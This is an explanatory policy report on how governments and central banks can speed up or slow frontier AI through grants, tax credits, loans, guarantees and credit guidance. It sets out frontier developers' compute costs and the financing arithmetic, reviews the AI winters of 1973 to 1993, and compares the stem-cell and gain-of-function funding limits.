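# Public money and frontier AI: how governments and central banks can speed up or slow down its development

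## How public money reaches AI development

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build most of these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and they pay for the work mainly with money from investors, lenders and customers. Governments and central banks still influence what it costs. A ministry can fund research or buy a company's product, while indirect influence comes through the tax treatment of data centres, loan guarantees, electricity supply and bank lending rules. The state can also use most of these measures in reverse, to make development more expensive or harder to finance.

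### What a frontier developer pays for

The largest expense is compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that companies use to train and run AI models. The clearest figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and disclosed its finances in October 2026 ahead of a public share sale. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, or 58% of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that it spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* puts total operating expenses for that quarter at $17.5 billion, so compute still made up about 57%.

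The figures for OpenAI are less direct. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, relies on an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron made public. It showed costs of $34 billion in 2025, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI.

Most of Anthropic's compute does not serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* divided the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 into $2.38 billion for serving customers, at most $640 million for free access, and at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Only the customer figure comes from the accounts; the others are estimates, because Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and does not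 disclose the split. Final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, take up a small part of the research budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and only about $500 million of it on final runs, with the rest going to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A subsidy on chips therefore lowers the cost of experiments, training and serving customers alike. A government that wants to support only one of these has to attach conditions, which are hard to check when a company runs its chips as a shared pool.

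Staff cost much less than compute, although few companies report staff costs separately. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on running its models and $1 billion on staff during the months of 2025 when GPT-5 was its leading model. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they listed their shares. According to Epoch AI's figures from those accounts, which cover parts of 2025, staff made up 15% of expenses at MiniMax and compute 57%, while at Z.ai staff made up 23% and compute 62%. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Public support for salaries or doctoral posts may well matter for the supply of researchers, but it applies to a minor part of developers' spending.

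Electricity is also a smaller cost than public debate suggests. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical data centre with a capacity of one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership. (A separate Epoch AI estimate puts the up-front cost at $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware.) At the assumed power price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, Epoch AI's inputs imply an electricity bill of about $0.6 billion out of a total yearly cost of ownership of $8.5 billion, so free electricity would save the owner about 7%. Public decisions about power matter more for whether a site can open at all, because chips cannot run without a grid connection or a generator.

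### From the chip plant to the laboratory

AI developers own little of the equipment they use. Cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Microsoft, Amazon or a leasing company therefore usually claims any tax credit on servers, and the developer gains only if its rent falls or more capacity comes onto the market.

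Compute is scarce, so rents are unlikely to fall quickly. When Dwarkesh Patel wrote *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, the price of compute for immediate hire had risen by more than 40% from its February 2026 low, and Google was reportedly paying SpaceX about twice that price for a block of 110,000 chips. An owner who can rent out every chip at such rates has little reason to pass on a subsidy. The subsidy then reaches the laboratories later, if it leads someone to install chips that would otherwise not exist. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* explains, Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded its bookings in the third quarter and it had to buy $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute. If chip plants are already working at full capacity, extra money for buyers may simply raise the price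 chipmakers can charge.

Subsidies for chip plants do little to lower the cost of a data centre. In *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, the brokerage Bernstein estimates that chip foundries, memory makers and the manufacturers of chip-making machinery each receive only 3–4% of a data centre's capital cost. A grant that cut a foundry's costs by a third would therefore make the data centre only about 1% cheaper, even if the foundry passed on all the savings. A new plant can still matter a great deal if it removes a shortage. Memory may be one such case. According to Epoch AI, high-bandwidth memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% by the spring of 2026.

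General subsidies for chips or data centres also support many users other than the largest AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Smaller developers, openly available models, recommender systems and scientific applications probably use much of the rest. However, support may begin to reach the large developers more directly. Anthropic has begun to procure chips and install them in rented data centres, which Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* describes as a move toward a more capital-intensive business. Incentives for equipment buyers would then go to Anthropic itself rather than through a cloud company.

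### The instruments

A *grant* is money that a public body pays for a stated purpose and does not expect back. Officials choose the recipient and the project, and they can decline to renew the grant when it ends.

An *investment tax credit* reduces a firm's tax by a set share of what it spends on qualifying assets. At a rate of 35%, a firm that buys $100 million of equipment owes $35 million less. Any firm that meets the definition can normally claim the credit, so the legislature sets the rules but not the total amount claimed. A company without taxable profits gains nothing at first, unless the law allows it to take the credit in cash or sell it to another taxpayer.

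In a *public purchase*, the state pays for something that it or the researchers it supports will use, such as access to a model or processing time for universities. A long contract can be worth more to a young company than the revenue it brings, because the company can borrow against dependable future payments.

A public *loan* must be repaid, but it carries a lower rate than private lenders charge or goes to borrowers they refuse. With a *loan guarantee*, private institutions lend the money and a public guarantor promises to repay them if the borrower does not. US agencies budget for the expected loss on a guarantee, not its face value. If officials expect to lose 5% of the amount guaranteed, $500 million of budget authority supports $10 billion of lending.

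In a *share purchase*, the state becomes a part-owner of the company. The company receives cash that it never has to repay if it issues new shares, but receives nothing if the state buys shares from an existing shareholder. Ownership may give the state votes and a claim on profits, and it exposes taxpayers to losses.

*Liquidity support* is short-term lending to an institution or market that cannot obtain cash, normally against collateral (assets the lender may keep if the borrower fails to repay). A central bank that provides it when private lenders withdraw acts as *lender of last resort*. The aim is to help a sound borrower survive a panic, although soundness is hard to judge during one.

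Central banks and governments use *credit guidance* to steer bank lending toward or away from chosen sectors. One form is the *relending facility*, through which a central bank lends cheaply to banks on condition that they lend to a specified type of borrower.

A *public backstop* is a government commitment, stated or merely expected, to bear losses above some point. A *bailout* is government support for a firm or its creditors that prevents or softens the firm's failure. Governments can provide it through loans, guarantees or share purchases.

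| Instrument | Who authorises it | How to turn it against an activity |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Legislature votes the budget; ministry or agency awards | End the funding, or bar recipients from a line of research |
| Tax credit | Legislature | Repeal it, or tax the same equipment |
| Public purchase | Ministry or agency, within its budget | Exclude a product or supplier from public contracts |
| Loan | Legislature sets limits; ministry or state bank lends | Refuse credit, or attach restrictive conditions |
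| Guarantee | Legislature sets a ceiling; ministry signs | Rule out support, or make firms insure against losses |
| Share purchase | Ministry or state fund, under powers from the legislature | Sell the stake, or vote it against expansion |
| Liquidity support | Central bank; in the United States, emergency lending beyond the banks also needs the Treasury's approval | Refuse an asset as collateral, or lend less against it |
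| Credit guidance | Central bank, bank regulator or government | Cap lending to the sector, or require banks to hold more capital against it |

The measures in the right-hand column differ greatly in strength. Ending a grant only means that a project must rely on private funding, and Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. A tax on chips or a cap on bank lending also affects projects that never received public money.

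### Ten billion dollars of chips

Suppose a company buys chips for $10 billion, expects them to last five years, and finances them at 12%. That rate is its *cost of capital*, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders demand. Repaying the $10 billion with interest over five years takes equal payments of $2.77 billion a year. Each payment is the price multiplied by r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ), where r is the rate and n is the number of years. Epoch AI uses the same method for its model data centre, where each dollar of servers costs 24 cents a year and each dollar of buildings costs 13 cents.

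A company that borrows $10 billion at 12% to buy chips pays $13.9 billion over five years. A public loan at 6% would cut its annual payment by 14%, to $2.37 billion. If the rate stayed at 12% but a 35% tax credit reduced the amount to be financed to $6.5 billion, the annual payment would fall by 35%, to $1.80 billion. The United States offers a 35% credit for chip factories, which OpenAI asked Washington in 2025 to extend to AI data centres. The cheaper loan saves less because the chips wear out or fall behind newer ones before much interest has built up, so most of what the company pays is the price of the chips, which a lower interest rate can't reduce.

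The result changes with the life of the asset:

| $10 billion asset lasting | Yearly cost at 12% | At 6% | Saving | At 12% with a 35% credit | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years (chips) | $2.77bn | $2.37bn | 14% | $1.80bn | 35% |
| 20 years (a building) | $1.34bn | $0.87bn | 35% | $0.87bn | 35% |
| 30 years (a power station) | $1.24bn | $0.73bn | 41% | $0.81bn | 35% |

Low-interest loans therefore suit power stations and grids better than chips. How long chips last is uncertain, and the difference can affect annual costs as much as a large subsidy would. The data centre modelled by Epoch AI costs about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

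Halving the interest rate is also more than a guarantee has achieved in the market. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy Google-designed chips for Anthropic. A separate company borrows the money, owns the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the rent repays the debt. Broadcom, a chip company that profits from the deployment, promised to cover shortfalls on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The largest guaranteed portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. The same difference in rates would lower the yearly payment on the $10 billion of chips above from $2.54 billion to $2.36 billion, or by 7%. Even this overstates the value of the guarantee, because the holders of the 5.75% debt are also repaid before the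 others.

All of these percentages assume that somebody will lend. A guarantee can do much more than they suggest for a project that could not otherwise borrow at any rate. Anthropic announced its $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Nobody knows whether investors would have lent the other $30 billion without Broadcom, or at what interest rate. Epoch AI nevertheless concludes from the case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Google gave similar support to $15.2 billion of data-centre loans at five sites, so private companies have so far provided the kind of guarantee that a public body might offer.

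That conclusion depends on markets staying open, and the industry now relies on them more. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, and at all of them except Microsoft this spending now exceeds cash from operations, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. Anthropic has commitments of about $895 billion, nearly seven times its cash, with $70 billion due within a year. Digitec reports that the investment firm Blackstone expects agencies to rate Anthropic's debt BB+, one step below investment grade. If private lenders withdrew, a public guarantee could determine whether a data centre was built. A lending cap could stop a project that had no other source of funds.

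### Pace, place and financial stability

Arguments about public money for AI often confuse three aims. One is to speed up or slow down research. Money speeds up research only to the extent that it pays for work that would not otherwise have happened, which economists call *additionality*. A tax credit for a data centre that a cloud company had already decided to build improves the company's finances but does not speed up research. A restriction slows research only if the work does not move to another funder, firm or country. Such movement is called *leakage*.

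A government may succeed in shifting AI research from foreign companies to domestic ones, or from industry to universities, without changing the overall pace. If the world's chip plants sell everything they make, a subsidy that brings 100,000 more chips to one country takes them from buyers elsewhere. Similarly, buying shares from an existing investor changes who owns them without adding to the company's research budget.

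Central banks and finance ministries are mainly responsible for protecting the financial system. They worry that losses on AI debt could spread to banks, insurers and pension funds, and from there to borrowers with no connection to AI. They can address this risk without rescuing any developer. A central bank can lend to solvent banks while an AI company goes bankrupt, its creditors take the chips and a new owner puts them back into use. Rescuing a developer also does little for stability if banks hold little of its debt.

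The expectation of a rescue also affects the pace of research. If lenders believe that the state would step in to prevent a crisis, they accept a lower return today, and AI companies can afford to build more. Economists use the term *moral hazard* for the greater risks people take when they expect others to bear the losses. If a government rules out a rescue and lenders believe it, the companies' cost of capital rises at no expense to the budget. Lenders have reason to doubt such a promise, because the government would have to keep it in the middle of a crisis.

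## State funding of AI research, 1973 to 1993

For its first decades, AI research depended on a few public bodies, although private money had helped to start it. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 toward the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, and Bell Laboratories and IBM employed some of the founders. IBM's interest cooled around 1960, according to the National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*. From 1962 the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA (originally ARPA), paid for most American work on AI. The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) reports that the federal government also supplied the vast majority of university funds for computing research as a whole. Britain's equivalent was the Science Research Council, which McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* describes as the main funder of research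 at British universities.

Between 1973 and 1993, state funders cut their support for AI, restored it and then partly withdrew it again. Researchers call the periods of lost confidence and scarce money *AI winters*. Popular accounts usually date them to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, though historians disagree about whether the first one happened.

### The Lighthill report

By 1972 the Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, and researchers at Edinburgh were pressing it to buy an expensive American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill for an outside opinion. Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, had no background in AI. He spent two months reading the literature and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and four replies.

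Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered programs for practical tasks such as recognising printed characters, translating languages or working out the structure of a chemical. Category C used computers to model the nervous systems of people and animals. Category B, which he called both "building robots" and a bridge between the other two, covered work on general abilities, such as machines that coordinated a hand with a camera and programs that conversed in English or solved puzzles. He thought automation and brain modelling had clear aims and respectable, if disappointing, results, but he did not see the same case for robot building. He argued that AI was a single field only if robot building connected automation with brain modelling.

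Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the *combinatorial explosion*. Many AI programs solved problems by trying sequences of steps. With ten options at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve. A computer ten times as fast can therefore look only one step further in the same time. Researchers had hoped that general methods, such as proving theorems from the rules of logic, would work across many subjects. He found that programs succeeded only when programmers supplied detailed human knowledge of one subject, which let the program ignore most of the sequences. DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, worked well because its builders had studied the chemistry closely. Chess programs relied on a human formula for judging positions, and after 25 years of effort they played at the level of an English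 county club member.

Lighthill acknowledged one counterexample, a program that could converse in ordinary English about a table of toy blocks. Terry Winograd had written it as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and it gave many researchers new hope. Lighthill admired the work but pointed out that a large computer could barely manage a slow conversation about a few blocks. He expected the method to fail on a wider subject.

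The longest reply to the central charge came from Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex University, which housed one of Britain's two main AI groups. He argued that the letter B should stand for basic research, which aimed to find the principles that make intelligent behaviour possible in any machine, rather than to automate a factory or explain the brain. He added that this work had produced most of the programming languages and concepts used in automation and brain modelling. He answered that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and were studying how to write good heuristics, the rules of thumb that shorten a search. Nobody could yet know, he said, how far such rules would reach. He warned that it would be a disaster to support automation alone, because people under pressure to produce something useful have no time for general problems. Donald Michie,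 who led the Edinburgh laboratory at the centre of the dispute, contributed shorter comments, as did Roger Needham and Christopher Longuet-Higgins.

Lighthill's assessment of the technology held up well. He reported a common view that nobody in the twentieth century would build a general system able to learn across a large body of knowledge, and nobody did. His argument was weaker as a guide to funding, because it concerned the methods of 1972. The combinatorial explosion that limited search gave no reason to think that research into other methods would be wasted. The AI systems that eventually became general learn from huge volumes of data rather than depending on rules written by hand.

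### What British researchers lost

Lighthill made no costed recommendations. He forecast that robot building would continue to disappoint, lose prestige and then lose funding, and he addressed this forecast to the body that could cut the funding.

Accounts differ on how independent Lighthill was. An introduction later added to the report describes the commission as a request for an unbiased view. The historian Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) reinterprets the affair as an argument over how research relates to practical use. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), which draws on Agar's work, notes that the council worried about costs and gave Lighthill strong guidance about what it expected. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. He writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to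 justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. If Haigh is right, officials had largely made up their minds about Edinburgh before Lighthill began his review, and Lighthill's technical argument explains less of the cut than people usually assume.

The same introduction describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the council, which lasted almost a decade. It gives no figure for lost grants, and AI research continued. But the next attempt at a large British programme came only in September 1982, when the council's successor held a review meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a new name that avoided the words "artificial intelligence".

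### American money with conditions

In the 1960s DARPA funded its favoured laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon University without competitive review or a list of promised results. Congress made this harder during the Vietnam War, because many members thought the military had too much influence over universities. The National Academies cite the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which limited the Pentagon to research of "direct and apparent" military use, while Haigh cites a 1973 law specific to DARPA.

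Lighthill's report then gave American sceptics more material. It led the Defense Department to set up a panel on DARPA's AI programme, which raised some of the same questions. DARPA moved money from robotics to projects with a defined military purpose. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had committed heavily to a mobile robot called Shakey. Peter Hart, a researcher there, turned to expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. He later ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger and started his own business.

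DARPA also ended its speech recognition programme. From 1971 it spent $3 million a year on systems to understand continuous speech, and its advisers set a target of recognising 1,000 words spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. After five years, a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But nobody had fully settled beforehand how to test the systems, and some DARPA managers judged the programme a failure. The agency cancelled a planned five-year second phase.

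Private companies took over part of this work. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical approach to speech at Carnegie Mellon, joined IBM in 1975, moved to a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982 after Exxon left the business. DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech research in 1984 and gave Dragon a contract in 1986. In 1997 Dragon released a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. This is an early case of leakage, in which research continued after a cut because other funders wanted it. The Bakers also grew impatient with IBM's reluctance to sell simpler products, so the change of funder altered the work.

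American cuts were smaller overall than the term "winter" suggests. The National Academies found that DARPA's funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not fall much, although the agency demanded more reports and more tangible results. Haigh found that the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. It grew much faster than the society as a whole. Membership measures interest rather than grants or jobs, but this growth makes a general collapse of the field unlikely. Haigh suggests that the famous laboratories felt the change most and that their researchers later wrote the memoirs.

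### Japan's project and the two replies

Governments returned to AI in the early 1980s, and Japan moved first. In 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the ten-year Fifth Generation project to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge, run many processors in parallel and respond to ordinary language. Its cost is usually given as about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million. The researchers built working parallel machines, and in 1992 the ministry offered their software for free. Few people wanted it, because it was designed for unusual hardware and ordinary computers had improved quickly.

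The project had a larger effect abroad because of the fear it caused. Japanese companies had already overtaken American ones in televisions and motorcycles, and the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum warned that computers would be next and called for a national programme on the scale of the space shuttle. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh credits this campaign with much of the new public spending. Feigenbaum was not a neutral observer, since he was the leading advocate of expert systems and cofounded three companies.

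Britain sent a delegation to the Tokyo conference where Japan presented its plans in October 1981. The government then appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom, and the Alvey Programme followed in 1983. Its budget is usually given as £350 million over five years, with about £200 million from the state and the rest from industry. The programme paid for joint projects between companies and universities in chip design, software engineering, human-computer interaction and intelligent knowledge-based systems. The work on knowledge-based systems came directly from the review meeting of September 1982 and restored large-scale support to British AI. The programme did not give Britain a computer industry to rival the American and Japanese ones, and the government did not renew it on the same scale.

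In the United States, DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and committed $1 billion over ten years. It promised three military applications: an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving land vehicle, and a system to help the navy manage battles at sea. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes the plan as a pyramid. Better chips would make faster computers possible, faster computers would run better AI software, and the software would produce intelligent machines. DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its support before Roland and Shiman finished it.

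Fear of Japan was only one of the American motives, and it probably did more to win the money than to shape the research. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, linked the programme both to worries in Congress about Japanese competition and to President Reagan's military build-up. The Falklands War of 1982 had also shown how vulnerable a major power could be to guided weapons. Many DARPA veterans believed that advances in chips would have justified the programme anyway.

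The initiative changed both the amount and the kind of research that the federal government supported. The National Academies give these totals:

| Federal funding for AI research, $ million | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Strategic Computing | 57 | 94 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
| With Strategic Computing | 106 | 157 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Applied research as a share of the larger total | 58% | 60% | 68% | 67% | 69% |

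Strategic Computing added about $435 million to federal AI research in five years. About 60% of the programme's money went to industry, and established defence contractors held more than 20 of the 30 main contracts for software and AI. Funding for basic research also grew, from $44 million in 1984 to $86 million in 1988, so the applied work did not simply displace it.

The programme did not produce the promised machine intelligence. Speech recognition advanced well, but at the end of 1987 DARPA gave up on its self-driving land vehicle. Related work at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later self-driving vehicles. By the early 1990s the agency had continued the parts that worked, mainly parallel computers, as high performance computing.

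### Why the second winter came

At a conference in 1984, before the second AI winter, Drew McDermott of Yale described how one might unfold. He imagined the military vehicles failing, Japan giving up, every start-up closing and researchers renaming their projects to escape AI's reputation. Three separate things then went wrong, at least one of them before the problems with public funding.

Expert systems could work well within a narrow subject, but someone had to update their rules whenever the products or expert knowledge they covered changed. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to check the configuration of customers' computer orders, and it claimed that XCON and a related program saved more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Few other companies could afford that, and many found that they had to hire new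 experts to use software meant to replace experts.

Several companies sold expensive computers built to run LISP, the main programming language of American AI. This hardware market failed because engineering workstations from Sun Microsystems and others improved so fast that customers no longer needed a special machine. That would have ruined the manufacturers even if expert systems had succeeded.

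Public funding was the last to fall. Federal funding for AI was still rising in 1988, so a cut in the total cannot have started the crash, though DARPA's support for basic AI research fell that year from $44 million to $36 million, after doubling since 1984. Reagan-era budget cuts contributed to the retreat, but DARPA abandoned its vehicle and redirected its computing programme largely because it was disappointed with the results. The government may have contributed more to the boom than to the crash. Strategic Computing drew a great deal of corporate investment and venture capital into AI, which left more companies exposed when customers stopped buying.

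Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Relational databases also began as a bold idea that might not work in practice, and university researchers and start-ups brought them to market in the same years as expert systems. Customers found the databases useful, and the suppliers prospered. The comparison suggests that the quality of the product mattered more than how much any government spent.

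The slump also redirected research. Work on neural networks, which learn from examples, had been out of fashion since before the boom, and a standard AI textbook of 1983 dismissed it in two sentences. Its supporters continued through the 1980s and 1990s under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, and their methods led to the AI systems of the 2010s. According to a summary of Haigh's next column given in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, the loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ideas. The winter that hurt expert systems may therefore have helped the work that replaced them. The slump was not worldwide, as AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

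### How far the parallel goes

People who propose to slow AI by cutting public funds sometimes cite the AI winters as a precedent. According to Haigh, AI was once so vulnerable to government decisions because a few laboratories did most of the work, they needed large and expensive computers, and their research had no obvious commercial use to attract other sponsors. A few developers still do most frontier AI work, and their computers cost far more, but they now have paying customers and private investors. DARPA committed $1 billion to Strategic Computing over ten years. Even tripled for inflation, that sum would pay for only about four weeks of Anthropic's compute at its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026.

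If a research council cancelled its AI grants today, the cuts would therefore mainly affect universities. Their researchers still depend on public money, as Michie's did. Some work on ideas that companies consider too far from a product, much like the neural-network researchers of the 1980s.

The late 1980s offer a closer parallel than 1973 because private customers and investors were by then paying for much of AI. They lost confidence at about the same time as DARPA, and for much the same reasons. Having many funders protected the field from one official's bad opinion, but not from a disappointment they all shared.

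## Withholding public money from stem-cell and virus research

British officials cut AI funding after the Lighthill report because they doubted that the research would succeed. American administrations have also withheld money from research that was succeeding, because they objected to the method or feared an accident. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal money for work on human embryonic stem cells, and in 2014 Barack Obama's administration paused funding for experiments that make certain viruses more dangerous. Researchers could still legally do both kinds of work with other funding.

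### The stem-cell limit of 2001

Embryonic stem cells can grow into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, so researchers hope to use them to study disease and repair damaged tissue. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them from human embryos in 1998. The procedure destroys the embryo, and Congress had barred federal money for such work in 1995, so Thomson relied on money from Geron, a biotechnology company. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, invited grant applications for work on cells that others had already extracted. Bush took office before NIH awarded any grants, and his administration put the applications on hold.

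On 9 August 2001 Bush announced a compromise on stem-cell *lines*, populations of cells that keep multiplying in the laboratory. Federal money could support research on existing lines, but not the creation of new lines or any work on them. Only some of the existing lines qualified, according to Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*. Most of these were of little use for treating patients because they contained traces of the mouse cells scientists had grown them on. Even so, the compromise led to the first federal grants for this research, worth about $24 million in 2005.

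The rule did not restrict private, state or local money. But a scientist who worked on both old and new lines had to keep the two projects in separate laboratories, with separate equipment and staff. Fred Gage, who studied brain cells at the Salk Institute in California, told The Scientist (*Bush and Science at Loggerheads*) that he was limiting his work in the field because the arrangements took time and resources from other research.

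Private donors replaced federal money faster than the states did. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates that private funding roughly matched public funding in the years after the announcement. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. California's voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem-cell research in November 2004, but lawsuits delayed the bond sales until 2007. New Jersey became the first state to pay for research projects in December 2005. Two years later, the states had paid out only a small part of the money they had approved.

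*Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* reports that in some later years state money exceeded what NIH spent on stem cells. An article in The Scientist, *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, argued that Bush's limit had increased total funding by drawing in states, companies and donors. This claim is hard to test because nobody knows what NIH would have spent without the limit. Obama lifted the limit on 9 March 2009, and NIH approved the first newer lines that December.

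### What American research lost

Furman and his co-authors measured the effect through citations, since scientists who build on a discovery normally cite it. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells published before the limit and counted how many American and foreign papers cited them each year until 2007. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had also pioneered that field in 1998, but no federal rule restricted it, so it indicated how the American position would probably have changed even without the limit, as other countries invested more in science.

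In simplified form, the calculation is:

shortfall = 1 − (S after ÷ S before) ÷ (R after ÷ R before)

S is the number of American papers per foreign paper in stem-cell research, and R is the same ratio in the comparison field. If S fell from 1.0 to 0.54 while R fell from 1.0 to 0.90, the shortfall would be 1 − 0.54 ÷ 0.90, or 40%. The full model also adjusts for the age of each original paper and how often scientists cited it in general.

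Furman and colleagues estimate that American follow-up research was 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002–2003 and 29% below in 2004–2007. By 2007, with the limit still in force, the difference between American and foreign output was no longer statistically significant.

The limit itself can explain little of the shortfall in 2001, because Bush announced it in August and papers in this field appear six months to a year after a project begins. Furman and his co-authors blame uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, which they accept may also have caused part of the later decline. The result is also weaker when they compare the field with other stem-cell research, since only the shortfall of 2002–2003 then stands out. They distrust this comparison because many laboratories combined or switched between the two kinds of work, so the rule probably affected both.

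Wealthy universities recovered best. At the 25 leading American research universities, the average shortfall in output was about 33%, and output returned almost to the expected level after 2003. At other American institutions, the average shortfall was 46%, and output had not fully recovered by 2007. Scientists also worked with partners abroad. Papers by all-American teams declined most, while those that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001. Meanwhile, Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were increasing their support for the field.

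*Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* found no decline in the American contribution over time, but it focuses on later years and says the limit may have delayed American work after 2001. The two studies are consistent if the limit mainly delayed American work by several years, during which more of the research moved to universities with rich donors.

### The virus funding pause of 2014

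*Gain-of-function* research gives a microbe a new or stronger ability. The dispute is about experiments that could help a dangerous virus spread or make it more deadly. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that two groups made headlines in 2012 by enabling the H5N1 bird flu virus to pass through the air between ferrets. Their work prompted a year-long halt to H5N1 research. Supporters of such experiments, including the federal agencies that paid for them, argued that the work helps identify which natural viruses could cause a pandemic.

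NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) explains that the 2014 pause followed a series of accidents at government laboratories. That summer, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. Neither incident involved gain-of-function experiments, but both weakened confidence that leading laboratories could contain what they made.

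On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better able to spread among them through the air. It also asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily, which left many unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. The pause was to last until the government had assessed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy.

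The pause involved few projects. According to a question-and-answer sheet from the federal health department (HHS), NIH initially identified 18 and asked the scientists in charge to work out whether the pause applied. NIH warned that the number might change, and it later exempted several projects.

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when HHS introduced a review framework called P3CO. NIH now had to send an HHS panel any proposal likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen. Before NIH decided on funding, the panel weighed the risks against the benefits and considered whether a safer method could answer the same question. The framework applied to all potential pandemic pathogens, not just the three viruses covered by the pause.

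### From review to prohibition

President Donald Trump suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" by executive order in May 2025, pending a new policy. His administration released that policy in July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the earlier review rules with a ban on funding. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya described the policy as the first explicit prohibition of such research.

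The ban applies to experiments that meet two conditions. The experiment must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, which include making a microbe more transmissible, enabling it to infect new hosts and recreating an extinct one. It must also be capable of causing serious harm to society. Research that might meet both conditions goes to a single independent panel, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. Purely computational work remains eligible for funding unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of foreign concerns. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead set up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology.

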